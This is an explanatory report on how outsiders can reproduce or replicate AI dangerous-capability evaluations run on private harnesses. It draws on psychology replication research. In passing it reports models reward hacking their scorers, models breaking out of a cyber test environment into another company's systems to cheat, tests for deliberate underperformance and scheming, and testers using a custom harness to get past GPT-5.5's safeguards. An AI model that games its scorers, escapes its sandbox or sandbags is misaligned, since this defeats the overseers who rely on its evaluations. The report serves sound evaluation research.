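# Direct and Conceptual Replication of Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Run on Private Harnesses

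## Two kinds of replication, and the parts of an AI capability evaluation

Companies that develop artificial intelligence run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test new models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a pathogen. The results usually appear in a *model report*, which the developer publishes with the model (many developers say "system card" or "model card"). Much of the software behind the results stays inside the company. Anyone who wants to confirm a result, or judge whether someone else has, needs to know what it takes to repeat a study and what one learns by testing the same claim another way. Experimental psychologists have argued over these questions for decades.

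In a hypothetical but typical case, a developer states in a model report that its new model took over a simulated company network in 30% of attempts. The developer built the network, wrote the software that connected the model to it and decided what counted as a takeover, but has published none of this. An outsider can buy access to the model. What could that outsider do to check the 30% figure?

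The outsider could ask for the records of the attempts and recount the successes. They could also obtain or rebuild the same test and run it again, or build a different network with different software and see whether the model takes that one over.

### Reproduction, direct replication and conceptual replication

The recount is a *reproduction*, a rerun of the original analysis on the original data. Running the same test afresh is a *direct replication*, a new test of a claim with procedures and materials as close to the original as possible. Building another network is a *conceptual replication*, a new test of the same claim with different procedures, materials or measures.

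A well-known study of smiling shows how much the three can differ. In 1988 the psychologists Strack, Martin and Stepper tested whether a facial expression can cause the emotion it normally expresses. *Kinds of Replication* (Derksen and Morawski, 2022) describes the set-up. Participants held a pen between their teeth, which pulls the face into a smile, or between their lips, which makes a pout, and used it to mark how funny they found some cartoons. A cover story about how injured people manage everyday tasks hid the purpose. The smilers found the cartoons funnier than the pouters did, by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale.

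Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016) reported the direct replication in *Registered Replication Report*. Strack supplied the original materials, and 17 laboratories followed one vetted protocol, in which 1,894 participants held pens in their mouths. The difference shrank to 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.16), so the data are compatible with no effect.

Coles, March and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea with a wider range of methods in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*. Some of their 3,878 participants, in 19 countries, copied actors' expressions or posed their own faces on instruction. Both tasks could start or strengthen feelings of happiness. The pen task, which they also used, gave less conclusive results.

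Wagenmakers and colleagues put their data and protocols online, so anyone can attempt a reproduction by recomputing the difference for each laboratory, pooling the 17 numbers and checking whether the result is 0.03. A match would show that the arithmetic is sound but would provide no new evidence about smiling.

The two replications tested different claims, so their results do not conflict. The 17 laboratories tested whether holding a pen this way makes cartoons seem funnier, while Coles and colleagues tested the broader claim that moving the face can change how a person feels. Psychologists call the ability or trait they want to measure a *construct*, as distinct from the score their test gives. A conceptual replication tests whether a result holds for the construct or only for one particular test of it.

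Researchers have used these words loosely. The Center for Open Science admits in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that several of its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. The center now reserves "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data, as do Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*. The center uses "robustness" for a different but defensible analysis of the same data, and "replicability" for a test on independent data.

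The difference matters in practice. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports on a programme that checked published claims across the social sciences. Analysts reproduced results at least approximately for 74% of the 143 papers they tried, while replications with new data succeeded for 49% of 164 papers. The two sets of papers differ, so the gap does not measure how much success rates fall when new data are used. But the programme also found that the checks are only weakly related, so passing one is poor evidence of passing another. When outsiders recount a developer's successes and get the same total, they show little more than that the developer counted correctly.

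### From Lykken's three kinds to a matter of degree

*Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* (Lykken, 1968) distinguishes three kinds of replication. *Literal* replication duplicates everything, including the sampling, conditions, measurements and analysis. Lykken thought that asking the original investigator to run more subjects was about as close as anyone could come to it. *Operational* replication duplicates only the sampling and procedures that the original author wrote down, which tests whether other researchers can get the same result by following the published methods. *Constructive* replication deliberately avoids the original author's methods. The replicator receives only a clear statement of the supposed fact and devises their own way to test it.

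All three have a counterpart in the simulated-network puzzle. The outsider can ask the developer to rerun the test, rebuild it from whatever the model report describes, or start from the claim alone that the model can take over company networks.

Lykken's example of the middle course is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to add. The horse's trainer had been standing in its field of view, but nobody had listed this among the conditions of the experiment. When a replication left the trainer out, the horse failed. An AI test rebuilt from two paragraphs in a model report can have the same problem. If the rebuilt test gives 5% where the developer had 30%, the model may be weaker than the developer reported, or the two paragraphs may have omitted a condition that affects the score.

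In Current Contents (1984), Lykken called his three-way division an amateur analysis and recalled his surprise that philosophers of science had not already produced one. The division lasted until Schmidt (2009) reworked the subject in *Shall we really do it again?* As Earp and Trafimow (2015) recount in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Schmidt reduced Lykken's kinds to "direct" and "conceptual", and psychologists adopted both terms, although one review across disciplines counted 18 types of replication.

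Schmidt also gave five purposes for replication, which Zwaan, Etz and colleagues (2017) list in *Making Replication Mainstream*: to catch chance findings, to control for artifacts of the method, to catch fraud, to see whether a result extends to other populations, and to test the same hypothesis by a different procedure. No single study can serve all five purposes. Current definitions still emphasize the purpose of a replication. Elsherif and Evans, in the glossary entry *Conceptual replication*, add that people often run conceptual replications to find the conditions under which an effect stops appearing.

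The difference between direct and conceptual replication is a matter of degree. Crandall and Sherman (2016) call the distinction "continuous rather than categorical" in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, and Earp and Trafimow, who put more weight on direct replication, agree that no absolute line exists. Something always changes between two studies, even if only the date and the people. Zwaan and colleagues count a replication as direct if it recreates the elements that researchers currently believe are necessary for the effect. For example, a memory test from the 1980s that asks which currency Italy uses needs a new answer key today, but it is still the same test.

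People disagree, however, about which elements are necessary. The 17 laboratories filmed their participants to check how they held the pens, which was not part of the 1988 procedure. Strack objected that a camera could make people self-conscious and dampen their amusement. Derksen and Morawski report that one later experiment supported his objection, but a meta-analysis of 138 facial-feedback studies found that filming made little difference. Some psychologists doubt that direct replication is possible in their field at all, but the two labels are still useful as the ends of a scale.

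### One run, from prompt to percentage

The developer's 30% depends on a model version, a set of tasks, a harness, a budget, a scorer and analysis code. *Tooling* means everything that goes into the result except the model. In the puzzle, the outsider has access to the model but to none of the tooling.

A *model version* is the exact set of weights that the developer tested. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. One product name can cover several versions. Results also depend on how much the model is allowed to reason before it answers and on which safeguards filter its requests and replies. With safeguards on, a model may refuse to attack the network, and a refusal looks like inability unless someone counts refusals separately.

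The *task* gives the model a starting point and a goal. In this case, it might start with a login on one office computer and have to read a file that only the network's administrator can open. The task's *environment* here is a set of virtual machines with user accounts, shared folders and a few weaknesses that the designers planted.

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a network it needs a *harness*, the software around a model that lets it carry out a task: prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries. The harness first sends the model a prompt with the goal and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, such as a scan for other machines. The harness executes the command, adds the output to the record of the run, and sends the longer record back to the model for its next command. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. If the record outgrows what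 the model can take in at once, the harness has to discard or condense older material.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for outside testers, calls this condensing "compaction". OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.5 performed better on the company's own cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the harness used compaction, which is one of several signs that a harness can change a score substantially.

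The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it uses up its *budget*, the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money it may use on a task. Harness and budget are both part of *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI advises evaluators to report it as performance under that harness and budget, and as only a lower bound on what the model can do.

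Next, the *scorer* determines whether the attempt succeeded. In the network example, it might compare the model's submission with the contents of the administrator's file. Automatic scorers are cheap to run and consistent, but models sometimes get past them by *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through a shortcut that does not show the ability under test. For example, a model might find a copy of the answer in a folder that the designers forgot to close. Human reviewers can catch such cases, which can change the main result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time the same task takes a person. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. OpenAI reports that it fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

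The last part is the *analysis code*, which turns the recorded successes and failures into one number. Suppose the developer built ten networks, let the model try each one five times, and saw 15 of the 50 attempts succeed, which gives the published 30%. If the model succeeded at least once on six of the ten networks, a developer that counts networks rather than attempts would report 60% from the same runs. If the environment crashed during five of the failed attempts and the developer leaves those out, the figure becomes 15 out of 45, or 33%. Each of these numbers is defensible, but a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell how it was calculated.

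A reproduction requires the stored records and the analysis code. A direct replication requires the model version and all the tooling, or a description good enough to rebuild it. A conceptual replication requires only the model version and a clear statement of the claim, so it is the only one of the three checks that an outsider can carry out without the developer's help beyond ordinary access.

Developers have good reasons for keeping tooling private. OpenAI recommends private or newly built tasks where possible, because public tasks can appear in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will get a score that overstates its ability.

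### What dangerous-capability evaluations are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats a skill as dangerous when it weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a specified harm. The same model may therefore help a novice much more than a state laboratory, or help the laboratory much more if the novice lacks equipment that advice can't replace.

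Cyber attack suits automated testing best because it happens entirely on computers and success is easy to verify, but the results can be odd. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The outcome was worthless as a score on the intended tasks, but it was better evidence than any score that the models could break into a real company.

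In biology and chemistry, evaluators can't safely test the whole process of making a weapon, so they measure parts of it. They ask models knowledge and troubleshooting questions, or run an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The choice of part matters because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different constructs. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing a multistage procedure.

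Autonomous AI research is the third main domain. Evaluators give a model an AI engineer's tasks, such as making a training program run faster or designing and running an experiment. The concern is indirect because models that can do this work could speed up the development of more capable models, leaving people less time to find out whether those are safe.

Evaluation results matter because developers base decisions on them. A company may set a capability level in advance and commit to stronger safeguards, a restricted release or a delay if a model reaches it. This link is familiar enough that testers design experiments around it. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might block its deployment, and according to OpenAI it still answered correctly. Release decisions depend on two kinds of claim. An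 *existence claim* is that a model can do something under at least one feasible setup. A *below-threshold claim* is that it cannot reach a stated level of danger under any feasible setup. A weak harness is more likely to cause errors in below-threshold claims, and such an error can put a dangerous model into general use.

### How the parts line up with a psychology study

Lessons from psychology apply to AI only as far as the parts of the two kinds of study correspond. They correspond fairly well, and the largest difference makes replication easier in AI. People change between sessions, partly because they took part in the earlier one, and Zwaan and colleagues give this as a reason why exact replication is impossible in psychology. A model version retains nothing from its last test unless someone gives it the record. As long as the developer still serves the same weights, an outsider can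 test the same version repeatedly, though its answers will vary because they are normally generated with some randomness. Once the developer withdraws the version, people outside the company can no longer test it.

| Part of a psychology study | In the smiling study | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | Where the mapping fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,894 people in 17 laboratories | Model version, with its reasoning setting and safeguards | Testers can rerun a model version exactly while the developer still serves it. Nobody can rerun a human sample. |
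| Manipulation | Pen between the teeth or between the lips | Harness and budget | A psychologist compares conditions. Many capability evaluations have only one. In an uplift trial the manipulation is access to the model, and the participants are people. |
| Instrument | Cartoons and a rating scale | Tasks and their environment | A psychologist can recruit people who have never seen the materials. If a model version saw the tasks in training, every copy of it did. |
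| Coding | Checking on film that participants held the pen correctly, and recording their ratings | Scorer, plus human review of the records | A participant cannot tamper with the coding. A model with tools sometimes can. |
| Analysis | Difference between smilers and pouters, pooled over laboratories | Analysis code | More participants tell a psychologist about people in general. More attempts by one model version tell a tester about that version only. |

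## Writing the claim down in a form that can be tested

A conceptual replication starts from a clear statement of the claim, which model reports often lack. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. One of its models had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be sufficient. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people past the bottlenecks in making weapons of mass destruction, but did not say how much help would be too much. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute such claims, even with good tooling.

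The hypothetical developer's headline, that its model took over a simulated company network in 30% of attempts, is more precise but still ambiguous. It could mean that the model can take over a company's network, that it scores 30% on one private test, that it beats the previous model, that it is still too weak to threaten real companies, or that it would help a criminal. Each interpretation needs different evidence, so the first step is to write down which one the developer is asserting.

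### Five kinds of claim

The list below sorts claims by what an outsider needs in order to check them. The categories are this report's own, not an established taxonomy.

1. An existence claim with an output that outsiders can check. A developer announces that its model found a flaw in a widely used program. Anyone with the program and the details can see whether the flaw is real.
2. A score on a private test suite, such as the 30%.
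3. A comparison. It may rank two models, describe a trend over several, or assert that only this model can do something.
4. A below-threshold claim, for example that the model cannot take over a well-defended network under any feasible setup.
5. A claim about uplift to people, for example that novices with the model get further into a network than novices without it.

One sentence can contain several claims. For example, "Only this model can do it" combines an existence claim about one model with a below-threshold claim about every other model.

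An existence claim has to state what help the model had, because confirming that a flaw is real doesn't show how much people helped to find it. Some help is legitimate. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) favours human intervention when a model runs into a CAPTCHA or a failed server, because such obstacles have nothing to do with the ability under test.

Uplift claims differ from other capability claims because they describe what people can do with a model's help. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that cannot create it on its own. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes uplift trials from capability evaluation. An uplift claim has to specify who the people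 are and what the comparison group had to work with.

### Capability as a maximum over harnesses

The other four kinds concern what a model can do, and one definition connects them. The capability of model version M on task T at budget B is the highest valid score that M reaches with any harness feasible at that budget:

C(M, T, B) = max s(M, h, T), where h ranges over all harnesses feasible at B

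Here s(M, h, T) is the share of attempts that M would genuinely complete with harness h over a very long series of attempts. Suppose only three harnesses are feasible, and the model's success rates with them are 10%, 30% and 45%. Its capability is 45%. A developer who built only the middle harness would correctly measure 30%, and an outsider who built only the weakest would correctly measure 10%.

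If capability is defined as a maximum score, any valid independent score is a lower bound on it, so outsiders can raise the estimate but never lower it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a single simple harness, accordingly describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

An existence claim is a claim that C is above zero or some stated rate, and a result above that threshold on one harness proves it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, agree that a completed task is conclusive, but add that nobody knows how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

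A below-threshold claim is a claim that every feasible harness scores under the threshold. Failures with some harnesses don't show that the rest would fail, and although a finite budget may limit the number of feasible harnesses, there are still far too many to try. Repeated attempts with one harness don't solve this problem. Zero successes in 50 attempts rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 6%, but only for that harness. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in the original test and all of them once other researchers had rebuilt the harness and allowed several attempts. They conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is only slightly milder, describing current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

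The developer's 30%, by contrast, is the value of s for one private harness on one private set of tasks, so an outsider who gets 10% or 45% with other tooling has not contradicted it. Checking whether the figure is right requires a recount, or a rerun with the original tooling or a faithful copy.

Luck affects the measured success rate because testers see only a sample of attempts. If the true rate is 30%, five attempts produce three or more successes about 16% of the time. If a tester makes five attempts on each of ten harnesses with that same true rate, there is an 83% chance that at least one harness produces three or more successes. Anyone who reports the best of many harnesses should first test that harness again with fresh attempts.

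### What can support a below-threshold claim

Developers cannot prove that a model is below a capability threshold, so they support the claim with an argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the premises. A red team, people who play the attacker, must have found the strategies that could cause unacceptable harm, and must be about as good at finding them as real users and the AI itself. Any model that could carry out those strategies must also be able to pass a set of proxy tasks. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at them), and fine-tuning must reliably bring the ability out if it is there. Finally, the model must remain incapable as people modify it after release. Failed tests are direct evidence for only one of these premises, and the rest need their own evidence.

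*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument of this type that Google DeepMind wrote out for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that a model needs both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. It then used tests on proxy tasks as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. A critic therefore knows that refuting the argument requires showing either that the model has both abilities or that it could cause the harm without one of them.

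It also helps to leave a margin between the best measured score and the threshold in the claim. If evaluators can justify the assumption that no feasible harness would beat their best by more than 20 points, a best score of 30% supports a claim that capability is below 60%, with 10 points to spare. The 20-point assumption is the weak point of this argument and has to be based on evidence about how much harnesses affect scores. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends conservative thresholds, documented elicitation and independent review of the transcripts, though it acknowledges that such review has limits.

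### When an outside score is not a lower bound

The lower bound holds only for the same model version, with valid scoring and a comparable budget.

Versions of a model are easy to confuse. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, uses "model" for a group of versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. An outsider who succeeds with the public version has proved an existence claim about that version, but a failure reveals little about the version without safeguards, which may be the one in the developer's report. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, although they accept that if very little tuning brings out an ability, the original probably had it. A below-threshold claim that has to hold after fine-tuning therefore covers M and everything an attacker could easily make from it.

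Invalid successes, such as the reward hacking in METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, can push a score above the true capability, so that it is no longer a lower bound. Broken tasks and overly strict scorers lower the score, which leaves the lower bound valid but less informative.

Capability never falls as the budget grows, because every harness feasible at a small budget is still feasible at a larger one. An outsider who succeeds on a tenth of the developer's budget has therefore proved the existence claim for the full budget too. An outsider who succeeds only with ten times the developer's budget has not refuted a below-threshold claim made for the original budget. The number of attempts also matters. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

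### When the harness does the work

Read literally, the definition has a flaw, because a harness could do the task itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. They describe the ideal harness as a maximum over all possible harnesses, as the definition above does. The best harness the strong models found raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.91, and much of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. In the extreme case, a harness could contain the answers or pass the task to a stronger model, and then every model would have a capability of 100%.

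Harding and Sharadin find the same problem in what they take to be the working definition in machine learning, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. If someone tells a model to answer "57" whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct, but the model has not added anything. They propose instead that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model is "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, which does not require the model to have intentions. One test is to vary the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34".

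In the network example, a tester could move the planted weakness and, separately, rename the machines. A stored solution fails once the weakness has moved, but a model that is really attacking the network should find the new route and cope with the new names. A harness containing a general-purpose attack program would also pass this test, so the tester should swap in a much weaker model as well. If the score barely drops, most of it comes from the harness. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating very complex scaffolding as part of a new model, in which case the claim should name the whole system. The whole system is often what matters for safety, because a break-in does the same harm whichever component carried it out.

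The conditional account also changes how to read failures. Suppose the model refuses in 20 of 50 attempts and succeeds in 15 of the other 30. Its raw score is 30%, but it succeeds half the time when it tries. A below-threshold claim based on the raw score therefore counts refusals as evidence of inability. Harding and Sharadin would discard the 20 refusals, but they warn that the result becomes less reliable as more attempts are discarded. So "valid" in the definition has to mean that the model tried and that its own work produced the success.

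The two accounts give different answers if no feasible harness can get a model to try. The maximum is then zero, but the model may still have the ability under the conditional account, a difficulty that Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. Zero is correct for the model as it stands, but the conditional answer is a better guide to what happens if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away.

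### Feasible for whom?

A novice may be unable to build a harness that a professional can build in a week. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. Experts can build more harnesses than novices, and states more than experts, so the highest performance they can elicit also rises. A below-threshold claim can therefore be true for novices but false for states, and an expert's success refutes the claim only if the claim covers experts.

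The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers to match at least the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. These actors can be described specifically. The Code's glossary, for example, defines a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the target. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are classified. If the worry is a misaligned model acting on its own, the skill of human attackers doesn't limit what the model can do, because it might use abilities that evaluators never found.

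These categories are also shifting. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, models wrote the harnesses, working from only 195 labelled examples. A novice who can rent a strong model to write the harness may get a better one than they could write themselves.

### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

In May 2026 OpenAI published its own table of claims and the harness each one needs. The last column below adds the nearest of the five kinds.

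| Claim in OpenAI's table | Harness OpenAI recommends | What evaluators should report | Nearest of the five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: a system can complete a type of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, effort and cost, and why the setup is a fair proxy for the capability | Existence claim, or a private score |
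| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another under a shared setup | One shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, its cost and its known limitations | Comparison |
| Safeguard robustness: safeguards are sufficient against an elicited attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack for the relevant adversary | Safeguard settings, attack strategy, harness and budget | Below-threshold claim about the model and its safeguards together |

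The table has no row for uplift or for the claim that a model is itself too weak to be dangerous. Strong elicitation comes closest to covering the second, but even the strongest harness gives only a lower bound on capability. A claim that safeguards are robust has the same logical form as a below-threshold claim, because it requires every feasible attack to fail and one successful attack refutes it. OpenAI describes one such attack on GPT-5.5. The UK government's testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness around a single attack pattern, which got past the safeguards across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied.

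OpenAI wants models compared in a shared setup, so that a difference in scores reflects the models. Harding and Sharadin object that the same conditions can handicap one model more than another, and would give each model the conditions that suit it best. OpenAI concedes that a custom harness for every task and system would be ideal for maximum elicitation, but considers it impractical. A shared harness also helps replication, because outsiders can check the claim that A beats B with that harness if the harness is public. The broader claim that A is more capable than B requires an upper bound on B's capability, which no test can supply.

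### Rewriting a vague sentence

Take a sentence like those in the reports: "The model is not yet able to reliably carry out professional-level attacks on company networks." Carro and colleagues list what an evaluation should specify, including the identity of the system, its operating conditions and budget, the criteria for success and the metric. A below-threshold claim also needs an attacker and a threshold. With invented numbers, a testable version could read:

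> With its weights of 2 November 2026, its highest reasoning setting and safeguards off, the model takes over fewer than 20% of company networks that have 20 to 50 machines, current security updates and ordinary configuration mistakes. It starts with one employee's login and has one attempt per network. The claim covers any harness that three professional penetration testers could build in a month, with at most 50 million tokens per attempt and no human help during an attempt. An attempt succeeds if the model submits the contents of a file that only the administrator can open, and reviewers find no shortcut that a real network would lack.

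An outsider with access to that version can now try to refute the claim without the developer's tooling. They build networks that fit the description and look for a harness with which the model takes over clearly more than 20% of them. If they find none, the claim stands but remains unproved. The developer's evidence belongs in a separate sentence, such as "With the best of four harnesses, the model took over 6 of 100 private networks." Readers can then see that the developer tested only four harnesses, while the claim covers all feasible ones.

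The threshold needs a justification too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training affects reasoning, counts a task as within a model's capability only above a set success probability, which excludes lucky guesses. For dangerous abilities, such a threshold can be too high. If failed attempts carry no penalty and are independent, a success rate of 1% gives an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 tries. OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. At €20 an attempt, a 1% success rate means an expected cost of €2,000 per takeover, which is very little for an attacker with €1 million to spend. A developer who sets the threshold at 20% would have to explain why such an attacker could not keep trying.

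## What missing materials and code cost replicators in psychology

An outsider can work out what to test from a precisely worded claim, but needs the developer's tooling to find out how the developer arrived at its own figure. Psychologists who check published papers often lack the equivalent materials, and in the past decade they have measured how much this hinders them. Missing analysis code mainly blocks reproduction, while missing instruments (the questionnaires and tasks that produce the scores) block direct replication and leave conceptual replicators unsure which construct to match.

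### Missing analysis code

The largest body of evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that checked social-science claims. The US military research agency DARPA funded it, and the Center for Open Science reported on it. Miske and colleagues, who ran the reproductions, drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. They looked for each paper's data and code in the paper and online, then emailed the author for whatever was missing. They got data for 146 papers (24.3%) and also got code for 122 of those. For another 37 papers, they found only the source data from which the authors had built their dataset.

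Analysts then tried to recompute the statistics behind each claim, such as the sample size, the effect size and the p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect). They counted a match as exact if every number agreed, and as approximate if every p-value was within 0.05 of the original and every other number within 15%. If any number fell outside those limits, the attempt failed. The rule is fairly lenient, since a published p-value of 0.04 and a recomputed one of 0.06 can count as an approximate match even though they fall on opposite sides of the usual cut-off for significance.

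The results depended heavily on what was available to the analysts. The counts include decimals because papers with several claims contribute fractions.

| What the analysts had | Papers | At least approximate match (95% interval) | Exact match (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 88.1% (81.4–94.6) | 75.0% (66.4–82.6) |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 72.9% (54.8–89.4) | 43.2% (25.5–63.0) |
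| Source data only, so they rebuilt the dataset | 39.7 | 38.1% (24.2–52.4) | 11.0% (3.2–20.6) |

Of all 145 papers, 72.1% matched at least approximately. (The Center for Open Science's summary gives 74% of 143 papers.) Even with the code, a quarter of the papers in the top row fell short of an exact match, though for about 63% of that row analysts had to do little more than run the original script.

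The gaps between the rows do not measure the effect of sharing code, because nobody assigned papers to the rows at random. Authors decided what to share, and those who share their code may also keep better records. Political scientists and economists shared more data than other researchers, and their journals more often required it. Analysts also chose papers partly by whether they knew the methods and software. The data-only row contains 22 papers, and its interval for approximate matches overlaps with the one above it. In the bottom row, analysts lacked the prepared dataset as well as the code, so the fall to 38% reflects both losses. The clearest difference is in exact matches, where the intervals for the top two rows don't overlap.

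The table excludes most papers because they had no usable data. Counting those papers as failures lowers the success rate from 72% to 17.5%. Miske and colleagues stress that missing data make a result uncertain but don't show that it is wrong. A failed reproduction doesn't prove an error either, since the analyst may have misread an incomplete description.

In a smaller study, *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce results from 35 articles with usable data in the journal *Cognition*, which had begun to require authors to share data but not analysis scripts. They chose simple analyses of the kind found in an introductory statistics textbook and accepted any number within 10% of the published one. They reproduced every target number for 22 articles, but needed the original authors' help for 11 of those. For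 the remaining 13 articles, at least one number still failed to match after the original authors had helped.

Hardwicke and colleagues traced the difficulties in reproducing results to 57 problems, 30 of which came from unclear or incomplete descriptions of the analysis. One article reported excluding participants whom the team could not identify in the data file. Another didn't mention an unusual way of calculating standard errors. The scientific conclusions were mostly unaffected. Only 64 of 1,324 numbers were off by 10% or more, and no p-value crossed the 0.05 threshold. The missing scripts mainly made checking slower and dependent on the goodwill of the researchers being checked.

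In *Share the code, not just the data*, Laurinavichyute and colleagues (2022) examined 59 papers from the *Journal of Memory and Language*, which had asked authors to share their data and code. They could reproduce between 34% and 56% of the papers, depending on how strictly they defined success. The best predictor was whether the analysis code was available, which was associated with an increase of almost 40% in the probability of success. This comparison is observational too, so part of the difference could arise because careful authors are more likely to share their code.

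Code matters because the same data can support many reasonable analyses. In another part of SCORE, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data for each. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, and 57% came within 0.2. The conclusions held up better, with 74% of reanalyses agreeing with the original, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

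More complex analyses are even harder to reproduce. Flake, in *Measurement and the Next Generation of Open Science Reform*, counts at least 45 decisions in one common way of checking whether two translations of a questionnaire give comparable scores. Flake, who has a doctorate in measurement, thinks nobody could reproduce such an analysis from an ordinary methods section.

The simulated-network case has the same problem on a small scale. The developer's 50 stored attempts give 30%, 33% or 60%, depending on how the analyst counts them. An outsider who gets 33% from the records without seeing the code can't tell whether the developer made a mistake or counted differently. A few lines of analysis code would show which. Asking for that code is a small request, because the developer can usually release it without revealing the tasks or any method of attack.

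### Missing instruments

A replicator who collects new data can often manage without the original analysis code, but not without the instrument. *Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) cites a review of 433 rating scales from a leading journal of social psychology. The journal's papers gave no source for 40% of the scales, did not state the number of questions for 19%, and omitted the response options for 9%. Even a scale's name may not identify the version used. The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, for example, has versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items.

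Scoring adds further choices. A researcher with a ten-item questionnaire could add up any non-empty subset of the items, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible totals. Few of these would be sensible, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters*, researchers commonly added or removed items, or merged several scales into one index without a clear reason.

Flake and Fried call choices like these *questionable measurement practices* when they raise doubts about whether the instrument measures what the researchers say it does. The term does not imply dishonesty, and often the information is just missing. Flake and Fried ask authors to define the construct, justify their choice of instrument, describe the instrument fully, explain how responses become a score, report any changes, and say why if they created a new instrument. A reader of a model report could ask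 the same questions about the developer's tasks and scorer.

Evidence that an instrument measures its construct is even scarcer. Psychologists call this property validity and distinguish it from reliability, which is only consistency. A vocabulary quiz labelled as an intelligence test might rank people the same way every week and still measure mostly vocabulary. In the review that Flake summarises, authors reported nothing beyond reliability for 97% of the scales with no source and 79% of those with one.

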